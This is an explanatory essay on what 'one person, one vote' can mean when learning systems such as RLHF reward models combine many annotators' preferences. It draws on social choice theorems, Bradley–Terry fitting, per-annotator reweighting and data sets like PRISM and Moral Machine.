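# Equal weight per person when learning systems combine many people's preferences

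## What is being combined, and what equal weight could mean

Preference aggregation means turning the judgements of many people into one collective result. Elections do this with ballots. Learning systems do it too. A recommendation service ranks items for millions of users with different tastes, and a company that trains a language model asks people which of two answers is better, then trains the model towards the answers they preferred. The people disagree, but the finished system has only one way of behaving, so the process gives each person a weight. Designers often don't set that weight explicitly, and it instead follows from how they collected the data and which formula they fitted to it.

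Suppose ten people compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. Six prefer A and four prefer B. Nine of them state their judgement once, but the tenth, who prefers B, states it 91 times. The data set then holds 100 comparisons, where a comparison is one judgement by one person that one option is better than another. B wins 94 to 6 if we count comparisons, but A wins 6 to 4 if we count people.

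This lopsidedness also arises in real systems. *Equality of Voice* (2018), a study of recommendations based on the activity of a website's users, describes how a hyperactive user has far more influence on the outcome than an occasional one when a site treats activity as votes.

### The political principle

"One man, one vote" became a common slogan in English around 1880, partly through the pamphlets of the British trade unionist George Howell. At the time, some Britons could vote in several constituencies and many adults could not vote at all. In the United States, the principle became constitutional law in the 1960s. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of deciding statewide primary elections by "unit votes" allotted to counties. Echols County had two unit votes for 1,876 residents, while Fulton County had six for 556,326. By the plaintiff's arithmetic,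 one resident of Echols had as much influence as 99 residents of Fulton. Each voter cast one ballot, but the system gave those ballots unequal weight when they were counted.

A year later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same thinking to state legislatures. It held that districts of unequal population have the same effect as a law multiplying some citizens' votes by two, five or ten. Drawing on its earlier cases, it required equal representation for equal numbers of people. In the ten-person example, the keen participant's multiplier is 91. But that participant earned the extra weight by doing extra work, which the others were presumably free to do too, whereas a resident of Fulton County could escape the formula only by moving.

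### Anonymity and its companions

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, the standard formal version of equal weight per person is called anonymity. Participants are the people whose preferences a system combines, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that turns their reports into one result. The rule satisfies anonymity if swapping reports among participants never changes the result. Equivalently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* puts it, the decision depends only on how many voters chose each ballot. For example, if A beats B by six votes to four, A would still win if a different six people had cast the votes for A.

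Anonymity is a weaker condition than it sounds. It rules out privilege attached to a particular person, but it doesn't limit how large a report may be. If a participant's "report" is everything they submit, counting comparisons satisfies anonymity, because B still wins 94 to 6 when the 91 comparisons come from somebody else. An election limits the size of each report by giving each voter one ballot. *Equality of Voice* does so by giving each user one ranking of the items, with the rankings of less active users inferred from the site's data on their tastes. Much of the disagreement over equal weight in learning systems is about which unit of input to equalize.

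Neutrality and Pareto efficiency also recur throughout the literature. A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that relabeling the options relabels the result in the same way. A rule that keeps the current answer unless two thirds of the participants want to replace it is not neutral. If six of ten participants prefer A and four prefer B, B stays in place if it was there first. A rule is Pareto efficient if it never chooses an option when everybody prefers the same alternative to it. If all ten participants preferred A, a rule that chose B would fail this condition.

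A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of a rule that is not strategyproof. Three voters choose among X, Y and Z, the option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier option. One voter will vote for X and another for Y. The third likes Z best, then Y, then X. If the third voter honestly votes for Z, all three options tie and X wins, which is this voter's worst result. The voter can make Y win instead by voting for Y.

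With two options, these conditions fit together comfortably, and May's theorem singles out majority rule. In the ten-person example, with one vote each, a supporter of B gains nothing by voting for A. A third option changes the picture. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and independently the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, proved what is now the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It concerns rules that always return a single winner from three or more options, use no chance, and allow participants to hold any preferences whatever. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

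- it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed participant's favourite always wins;
- it has an option that can never win, whatever the participants report;
- it is open to manipulation, meaning that some participant in some situation does better by misreporting.

An anonymous rule has no dictator, and under a Pareto-efficient rule any option can win, because everybody might rank it first. A rule with both properties can therefore sometimes be manipulated. The theorem does not establish how often manipulation is possible or how much a dishonest participant could gain.

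The result depends on each assumption, and dropping one can avoid it. If the options lie on a line and, on each side of their own favourite, everybody prefers nearer options to farther ones, as people might with tax rates, then choosing the median participant's favourite is strategyproof. If chance is allowed, random dictatorship is strategyproof. It draws one participant at random and chooses what that participant prefers. It is anonymous when everybody has the same chance of selection, and in the ten-person example it gives A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Conitzer and Walsh are lukewarm about randomisation in general. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that each either depend on at most one voter's preferences or allow at most two options to win. Having only two options also avoids the result, but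 this is of little use for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible answers to almost any question.

### One ballot each still leaves the rule open

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count in the 18th century. It scores each option by counting how many times participants rank it above another option, across all ballots. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with 23 voters, reproduced here with the options renamed.

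| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X collects 20 points, Y 24 and Z 25, so Z wins. Adding up the head-to-head votes gives the same scores. For example, 15 voters prefer Z to X and 10 prefer Z to Y, which gives Z 25 points. Z wins despite having the fewest first-place votes because few voters put it last.

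Other rules elect different options. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Here it eliminates Z and elects X, 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle, with majorities preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The rule discards the narrowest majority, X's one-vote lead over Y, and elects Y. All of these methods are anonymous and take exactly one ballot from each voter, yet between them they elect every option on the list, so treating voters equally in this sense does not determine which option wins.

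### How a system learns from comparisons

Most language models learn from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Participants, usually called annotators, see a prompt and two candidate answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

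The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The model assumes that a participant prefers A to B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimise a sum with one term per comparison:

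log(1 + exp(r(rejected answer) − r(preferred answer))).

A term is close to zero when the preferred answer already scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer outscores the preferred one. The term does not include who made the comparison. In this approach, called pooled training, developers fit one model to everyone's comparisons together and ignore who made them.

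In the ten-person example, the best fit sets the gap between the two scores so that the predicted probability matches the observed share. B beat A in 94 of 100 comparisons, so B's score is higher by log(94/6), or about 2.75. If the developers had kept one comparison per person, the same formula would have made A's score higher by log(6/4), or about 0.41. A real reward model is typically a neural network that scores all answers with shared parameters, so comparisons on one pair also shift the scores of other answers. If every answer could have its own free score, the resulting order would match the Borda count.

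The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score and that disagreement is noise around it. On that view, it hardly matters whose comparisons are in the data set. When people want different things, the same procedure becomes a vote. Conitzer and colleagues call it a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation." That description seems fair for the ten-person case, where the fitted scores don't show that most of the people preferred A.

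The last step, training the language model, can enlarge the error. Developers call the model at this stage a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. They train it to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the idealised case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If A and B start out equally likely, the policy that learned from all 100 comparisons gives answer B 94% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 2. With one comparison per person, it gives A 60% and 69% of the time, respectively. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they too start from a pool of judgements.

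### Scoring vectors

Instead of pooling, developers can first learn each participant's preferences and then combine those preferences. They usually represent one participant's preferences with a scoring vector, which is a list of weights on an option's features. An option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues used this approach in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They learned a scoring vector for each of 1.3 million participants and averaged the vectors. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, later examined how such averaging affects minorities.

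Using one vector per person also does not guarantee equal influence, because longer vectors have more effect on the average. In a toy version with two features, pedestrians saved and passengers saved, participant one has the vector (2, 1) and participant two has (1, 2). The car can save three pedestrians or four passengers. Participant one scores these outcomes 6 and 4 and would save the pedestrians, while participant two scores them 3 and 8 and would save the passengers. The average vector is (1.5, 1.5), which gives scores of 4.5 and 6, so the car saves the passengers. If participant one's vector is instead (20, 10), it still ranks every pair of outcomes the same way, but the average becomes (10.5, 6), the scores become 31.5 and 24, and the car saves the pedestrians. Feffer and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by requiring every reported vector to have length one.

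Reward models sometimes take the same linear form, with a single vector for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which such a model violates even Pareto efficiency. Every participant prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model ranks them the other way round because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

### Five readings of equal weight

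"One person, one vote" can therefore mean at least five things in a learning system:

- Equal weight per judgement: every comparison counts the same, whoever made it, and B wins 94 to 6.
- Equal weight per ballot: every participant contributes one report of a fixed size, and A wins 6 to 4.
- Equal pull on the result: every participant draws the outcome towards their own position with the same force, however extreme that position is, a principle that El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, phrase as "one voter, one vote with a unit force".
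- Equal shares of the decisions: over many questions that split the group in the same way, the four who prefer B get their way about four times in ten, which pooled training does not ensure even with equal samples from each country, as *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found with Moral Machine data.
- Equal weight per unit of welfare: a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, so B should win if each of its four supporters cares more than one and a half times as much about the outcome as each of A's six.

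## Counting every judgement equally

Pooled training gives every comparison the same weight. This is hard to fault when the participants are all trying to measure the same thing. Suppose they are checking which of two answers gives the right date for a treaty, and each judgement is correct with probability 60%, independently of the others. The majority of 101 judgements is then right about 98% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on who made which judgement, so developers lose nothing here by deleting that record. A prolific participant's thousandth comparison is as informative as a newcomer's first, so counting it for less would waste evidence.

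Whether this argument applies depends on the participants' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the system behaves, much as a randomly chosen citizens' panel might. When annotators stand in for the designers or report on an objective fact, developers can treat their disagreement as noise and average it away. When the fact is what a community finds offensive, developers want to measure the disagreement itself. When annotators have authority, there is no correct answer, so combining their judgements becomes a question of fairness. Coyne points out that somebody who only says which output they prefer need not be giving evidence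 about anything.

Even on the evidence view, counting every judgement equally makes sense only if the errors in those judgements are independent. The tenth person in the ten-person example, who states one judgement 91 times, has mostly repeated the same error or the same insight. Judging 91 different pairs would supply more evidence, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would affect all of them and wouldn't average out.

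Some recent methods no longer treat all comparisons as equally good evidence, but they still assume there is one true preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its label shows the true preference and not the opposite. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and concentrates its penalty on the minority that don't fit. That suits a data set with careless labels. Where people really disagree, a comparison that doesn't fit may be a minority opinion. In the pooled ten-person data, the comparisons that don't fit would be those from the six people who prefer A.

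### What the fit does when people disagree

Write σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to a win when the winner's score is ahead by t. Now take one option, y, and ask how the training loss changes as its score rises. Each comparison that y won, against some option z, contributes −(1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))) to the slope. Each comparison that y lost contributes +σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit the slope is zero, which means that

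sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all of y's comparisons = number of comparisons y won.

The fit therefore makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every option has its own free score, and every pair of options appears equally often in the data, the scores rank the options by Borda count, which is their number of wins. Counting a comparison of y with itself as half a win adds the same constant for every option. The predicted wins of y are then proportional to f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the options z. Since f is the same for every option and increases with t, an option with more wins must have a higher score.

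The proof does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford in 1957, but these early versions assumed the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for learning from human feedback.

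If every voter in the previous section's 23-voter election compares all three pairs, the fitted scores are about −0.17 for X, 0.06 for Y and 0.12 for Z. These scores reproduce each option's total number of wins. But the model predicts that Z beats Y 51% of the time, when 13 of the 23 voters prefer Y to Z.

No choice of scores could have avoided an error somewhere. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a cleaner example, in which three answers form a cycle and each beats the next two thirds of the time. To match that, each score would have to exceed the next by log 2. But the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these would add up to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A reward model with cruder features might not distinguish the three answers, and then the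 cycle would not appear in the data it can fit. Dong and colleagues find in experiments that the total error is often lowest for features of intermediate detail.

Many developers change the voting rule before fitting by reducing the labels on each pair to the majority verdict and treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of rivals each beats by majority. In the 23-voter election each option beats one rival, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie, whereas the Borda count elects Z.

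The Borda count tends to reward answers that few people object to. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct an example with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

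Short and long summaries each have an average score of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Pooled training still ranks medium first, because medium summaries win very slightly more than half of their comparisons against each of the other lengths. A comparison records only which summary won, so most of the information about how strongly the first two groups feel is lost.

The result also depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user give three answers the scores (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, pooled training ranks the second answer above the first. At 4% the order flips, even though the users' scores are the same, and more data would not help. Shirali and colleagues then estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center. Changing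 how often the options were compared with each other could alter the ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136. Counting every judgement equally therefore gives whoever chooses the pairs considerable influence over the result.

### A person's weight is their share of the labels

The same condition on the slope also shows how much each participant counts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that every participant's utility comes from a scoring vector over the same features the trained model uses. A query is a choice between two options, and α is the first option's features minus the second's. If v is one participant's scoring vector and w is the fitted one, the model picks the first option with probability σ(α·w). When it does, the participant gains α·v, the weighted sum of the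 feature differences, compared with the second option.

In this linear setting, the best fit satisfies

average of α × σ(α·w) = average of α × (share of labels for the first option),

where both averages run over the queries. Multiply both sides by v. The left side becomes the participant's expected welfare from the trained model, apart from a constant that does not depend on w. The right side becomes their welfare, apart from the same constant, under a much simpler procedure: for each query, draw one of its labels at random and do what that label says. The two procedures have the same effect on every participant's welfare.

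In the ten-person example, a random draw from the 100 labels selects one of the tenth person's labels 91% of the time and each other person's label 1% of the time, so the tenth person's weight is their share of the labels. Three of the others also prefer B, so the draw returns B with probability 94%, as does the model trained on the pooled data.

If participants always choose the option they truly prefer, and each person's share of the labels stays constant across queries, pooled training amounts to a random dictatorship in which some people are more likely to be selected than others. If the shares vary between queries, so do people's weights. Someone who labels only medical questions may dominate the model's medical answers and have no influence on its jokes. Under these assumptions nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, but this depends heavily on the idealised setting.

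The equivalence holds only if the queries in training follow the same distribution as the queries in use. It also concerns welfare averaged over all queries, so individual answers can differ. Finally, the model must choose answers according to its fitted probabilities. If a developer optimises harder for high scores, the nine other people lose even their small chance of deciding.

Equal shares would not protect everybody either. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran their analysis on 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a data set of preferences over language-model answers. Pooled training left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked answers by coin toss, and so did a lottery that gave all of them equal chances.

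### How unequal the shares are

Contributions to real data sets are often very uneven. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data for Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The random-label result implies that each of them had about 4% of the total weight on average. The paper also reports poor agreement, about 63% on average, between the company's researchers and the crowdworkers. That figure doesn't show whether the concentration did any harm, because it could come from careless workers who shared the researchers' standards or from careful workers with different ones.

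Volunteer projects show a similar pattern. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public collection of 461,292 quality ratings and more than 150,000 human-written messages, in which a few "power users" contributed a significant share of the data. Paid work with wider recruitment spreads the labels more evenly, though a few annotators still contribute far more than most. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, reports 3,603 annotators with a median of 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons. The most active annotator completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median.

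*3D Arena* (2025), a website where visitors vote on computer-generated 3D models, is a milder case. It had collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, only 3.7% of whom had cast more than 50. The paper takes this as a sign of broad engagement without "super voters", which is a little generous. The median user cast 8 votes, so the less active half of users cast at most about 26% of the total, while the most active 3.7% cast at least 12%.

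### Dividing by the number of comparisons

The obvious repair is to divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its author made. If participant i made N(i) comparisons, the loss becomes

sum over participants i of (1 / N(i)) × sum over i's comparisons of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

Every participant now has a total weight of one. In the ten-person example, each of the tenth person's 91 comparisons counts for 1/91, and the fit is the same as with one comparison per person. This reduces statistical precision somewhat, because the loss gives more weight to people who made few comparisons.

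How much this changes depends on whether active participants think differently from inactive ones. On a single pair, B's share of the pooled labels exceeds its average share per person by

covariance of N and p across participants / average of N,

where N is a participant's number of comparisons and p is the fraction of them that favour B. In the ten-person example the covariance is 5.4 and the average N is 10, which accounts for the whole 54-point difference between 94% and 40%. If activity and opinion were uncorrelated, the difference would be zero however lopsided the contributions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has an example of a small difference. The study computed a summary statistic over 44 cases twice, once with equal weight per pair and once with equal weight per annotator, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. A developer can run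 this check cheaply before deciding whether to reweight.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the per-person division in training and describe it as "one person, one voice". They built 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 participants from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models. They also weighted each participant by their chance of selection for a panel that matches the US adult population. To score the results, they had a language model rank the answers of differently trained models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

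The reweighted model beat the model from ordinary pooled training 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. A model trained on one panel of 145 participants, again with equal weight for each, beat ordinary pooled training 61.8% of the time using a tenth of the data. These results are encouraging for the combined changes. They are weak evidence about the effect of weighting people equally, because the experiment didn't test that change alone, and the larger gain came from the method that also changed the pool of people most.

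PRISM shows another weakness of reweighting. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that each PRISM conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. When only one person has labelled a query, that person's share of its labels is 100% whatever their weight. Reweighting can then work only indirectly, through the parameters that the reward model shares across queries, by changing how much each person's judgements affect the model's scores on other people's queries.

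The division also requires a record of who made each comparison, because without one nobody can calculate N(i). A stable pseudonymous number for each person is enough, but many data sets don't include one. *Whose Gold?* reports that HelpSteer2, another public data set, comes with combined scores and no annotator identities. It also reports that few preference data sets have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's labels separate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses votes from a site where visitors compare two language models' answers. The data do not identify the voters, and the study treats each vote as a separate user, although one person may have voted many times.

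The problem is easier to deal with during data collection. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied judgements about fair content moderation. In an earlier data set, annotators could label as many pairs of comments as they liked, so a few active people could have supplied most of the labels. For their own data set, the researchers recruited 1,000 annotators and gave each of them 20 pairs. Weighting every judgement equally then also weights every person equally, and no correction is needed.

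Knowing who gave each rating also allows corrections unrelated to voting power. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale from 0 to 100. Some squeeze their ratings together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. The method fits a slope and an offset for each PRISM participant, then pulls those estimates towards the population average, most strongly for people whose own data are least informative. This cut the error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.58% compared with using one conversion for everybody. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a participant would prefer stayed at 68.34%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale does not reorder the answers. Participants who give more ratings still have more influence, because the population average gives more weight to more precise estimates, and precision grows with the number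 of ratings.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Dividing by N(i) gives each person equal weight, but it does not recover what would be best for the average participant. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can do so from anonymous comparisons. They measure what is best by the average score that different types of user give an answer, weighted by how common each type is. They show that even the ranking of answers by this average cannot be learned if there are at least two types of user and two answers, under any continuous model of how scores turn into choices.

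Two made-up populations show why. In one, everybody scores A above B by 0.41, so each person prefers A 60% of the time. In the other, two thirds of the people score A above B by 2.2 and the remaining third score B above A by 8. The majority prefers A about 90% of the time and the minority almost never does, which again gives 60% for A overall. No amount of anonymous data can distinguish the two populations, yet the average score favours A by 0.41 in the first and B by 1.2 in the second.

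Developers could tell these populations apart by linking just two labels to each person. If each person is asked twice, and their answers vary independently around their own scores, the chance that somebody in the first population picks A both times is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the second it is about 54%, because the same people keep choosing A. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels like these to estimate how widely the score gap varies between people, and they use the estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. The correction is approximate, but developers only need to know which labels came from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues also prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover this variation from anonymous data, so even the approximate correction requires linked labels.

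If every type of user labels every pair of answers, unanimous verdicts provide an exact method for learning the average difference in score. Suppose type u scores the first answer above the second by d(u). The odds of a unanimous verdict for the first answer, against a unanimous verdict for the second, are the product of σ(d(u)) / σ(−d(u)) over the types, which equals exp(sum of the d(u)). That sum is the average difference multiplied by the number of types. In a simulation with three types of user who wanted answers of different lengths, training on unanimous verdicts raised reward models' agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

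However, the method ignores every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons must discard these disagreements to converge on the right policy. They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data with the average. This uses all the comparisons, but the developers must train and store several models and know which type each participant belongs to.

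## Counting every person equally, with one ballot each

Dividing the weight of each comparison by the total weight of that person's comparisons gives everyone the same total weight in the fit, but not the same ballot. Someone who compared three pairs of answers has told the developers nothing about the other pairs, so the fit depends on other people's judgements for those. In an election, everyone reports on the same options, and every report is the same size. The argument for counting such reports equally is clearest when there are two options.

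### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that four conditions on a vote between two options leave majority rule as the only possibility. Each participant reports +1 for A, −1 for B, or 0 for no preference, and the result is a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. The conditions are:

- Decisiveness: every possible set of reports leads to exactly one of the three results.
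- Anonymity: swapping reports among participants never changes the result.
- Neutrality: if every participant reverses their report, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and one participant moves towards A, then A wins.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof. Anonymity means that the result can depend only on how many participants chose each report, and the rest of the proof takes three steps.

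1. Equal support gives a tie. Suppose A won with equal numbers on each side. Reverse every report, and neutrality makes B the winner. But the reversed reports contain the same number of votes for each side as before, so A must still win. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out a win for B.
2. If A leads, A wins. Start with a lead of one vote, and change one of A's supporters to "no preference". The sides are now level, so step 1 gives a tie. Change that supporter back, and positive responsiveness makes A the winner. A lead of two reduces to a lead of one in the same way, and so on upwards.
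3. If B leads, B wins. Reverse every report and A leads, so A wins by step 2. Neutrality then gives the original vote to B.

In the ten-person example, A leads six to four. If two of A's supporters abstain, the vote is tied. If one of them then votes, A wins, and the other's vote would not change the result.

Each condition does separate work. Hansen lists a rule that breaks each one while keeping the other three:

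| Broken condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Majority rule, but a level vote returns both options as winners |
| Anonymity | Majority rule, but one named participant's vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | A wins only with more than twice as many votes as B |
| Positive responsiveness | An option wins only if everybody votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie |

The theorem assumes ballots of equal size. If each person could report any whole number, adding up the reports would also meet all four conditions. May's argument therefore supports majority rule among people who already have one ballot each, but the case for giving them one each has to come from elsewhere, such as the political principle. The theorem also doesn't protect a minority that loses every vote, a problem discussed in a later section.

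### What anonymity leaves open

May suggested that a group's choice among many options could be built from its preferences on each pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The majorities in the 23-voter election form a cycle, so they don't identify a winner. Arrow added that with more than two options, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and adding up ranks, as the Borda count does.

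Anonymity can also clash with neutrality when votes tie. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives the smallest case, in which one participant prefers A, another prefers B, and the rule must name a single winner. If the rule names A and the labels of the two options are then exchanged, B should win by neutrality. But the relabelled ballots are the same two ballots with their owners exchanged, so by anonymity A should still win. May avoided this by allowing ties.

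The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1983 when the clash occurs. No anonymous, neutral rule with a single winner exists if the number of options is a sum of one or more divisors of the number of voters, excluding 1 but allowing repeats. The divisors of 10 other than 1 are 2, 5 and 10, so with ten voters the clash occurs for two options but not for three. With three options, though, such a rule may have to elect an option nobody wants. Suppose five voters rank A, B, C and the other five rank B, A, C. Swapping A and B leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so an anonymous, neutral rule with a single winner can't elect either of them. It must elect C, which everybody ranks last.

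Pareto efficiency forbids that result, but requiring Pareto efficiency makes Moulin's condition much stricter. No whole number from 2 up to the number of options may then divide the number of voters. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) notes that most combinations of voters and options fail this test. Votes on a language model's possible answers always fail it, because those answers outnumber any group of annotators.

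In practice, the system has to break the tie somehow. Using a fixed order of the options violates neutrality, and following one chosen participant's ballot violates anonymity. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) observes that common rules such as plurality and Borda usually break ties anonymously and so give up neutrality. Xia proves that some way of breaking ties keeps both properties on every set of ballots where that is possible, and gives a fast algorithm for finding it when voters submit full rankings. If the system may use chance, a coin toss also treats every person and every option alike.

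The conflict matters less as groups grow, because ties become rarer. If 1,000 people each chose between two options by tossing a coin, they would tie about 2.5% of the time. In language-model training, when two answers have equal scores, the idealised training formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the starting model. The answer that was already more likely stays more likely, so this way of breaking ties is anonymous but not neutral.

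### Equal roles without anonymity

Anonymity may be more than equal treatment requires. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A wins the first two counties and the election. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B wins the second and third counties and the election, although A still has five votes to four. The rule isn't anonymous, because exchanging votes changed the result, yet no voter has a better position than any other.

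Bartholdi and colleagues propose a weaker form of symmetry to capture this. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts the first voter in the second one's place without changing any result. Voters 1 and 4 can trade places if their whole counties trade places with them. A rule that lets a committee's chair decide alone is not equitable, because nobody else can take the chair's place without changing some results. Under an equitable rule, every voter has the same chance of casting the deciding vote when all votes are independent and random.

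Small groups can nevertheless win. In the nine-voter case, four voters are enough if two are in one county and two are in another. In another example, 100 voters are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, where each row and each column is a committee. If all the members of some row and some column agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. A row and a column together have 19 members, so 19 voters can decide the outcome. Two such groups can never win for opposite sides, because every row shares a voter with every column.

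Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for any number of voters n there is an equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule under which 2⌈√n⌉ − 1 voters can win, where ⌈√n⌉ is the square root rounded up. They also prove that no equitable rule lets a group smaller than √n win. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the voters sit in a circle and rotating everybody never changes the result:

1. Take a group S that always wins when its members agree. Rotating S by k seats gives another group that always wins.
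2. Two winning groups must share a member, because otherwise they could vote for opposite options and both would have to win.
3. So for every k, some two members of S sit exactly k seats apart (for k = 0, count a member paired with itself).
4. There are n values of k, but S has only |S|² ordered pairs of members. So |S|² is at least n.

The Moral Machine data cover 1,303,778 people. According to the formula, 2,283 of them could decide the result under one rule, and no equitable rule would let fewer than 1,142 do so.

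A stronger symmetry condition requires that any two voters be able to take the places of any other two, in either order. Under this condition, majority rule is again the only neutral and positively responsive rule for almost all sizes of electorate. If the condition covers groups of six, this holds for every size. The county example fails the two-voter condition because two people from one county can't take the places of two people from different counties.

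A rule that takes the majority verdict within each of several equally large groups of annotators, and then the majority of the groups, is equitable because it gives every annotator an equal role. But equal roles protect people only before anybody knows who holds which opinion. A developer who draws the groups after reading the answers can often choose the winner, as in gerrymandering. Developers usually have the answers in front of them, which seems a good reason to insist on full anonymity.

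### Ballots for people who stayed silent

*Equality of Voice* applies the principle of "one person one vote" to lists that are the same for every user, such as trending topics and most-read news. It treats each list as an election with several winners. Because most people in a large online service give no opinion on most options, the method infers the missing ballots.

The researchers collected more than 230 million tweets from about 15 million U.S. Twitter users between February and July 2017. They treated each 15-minute interval in July as an election in which using a hashtag counted as a vote. On average, only about 7,800 people, or 0.052% of the users, voted in an interval, and only 35% of them voted just once. Votes were spread over at least 3,000 hashtags. Most of the topics that Twitter declared trending had support from less than 0.001% of the users.

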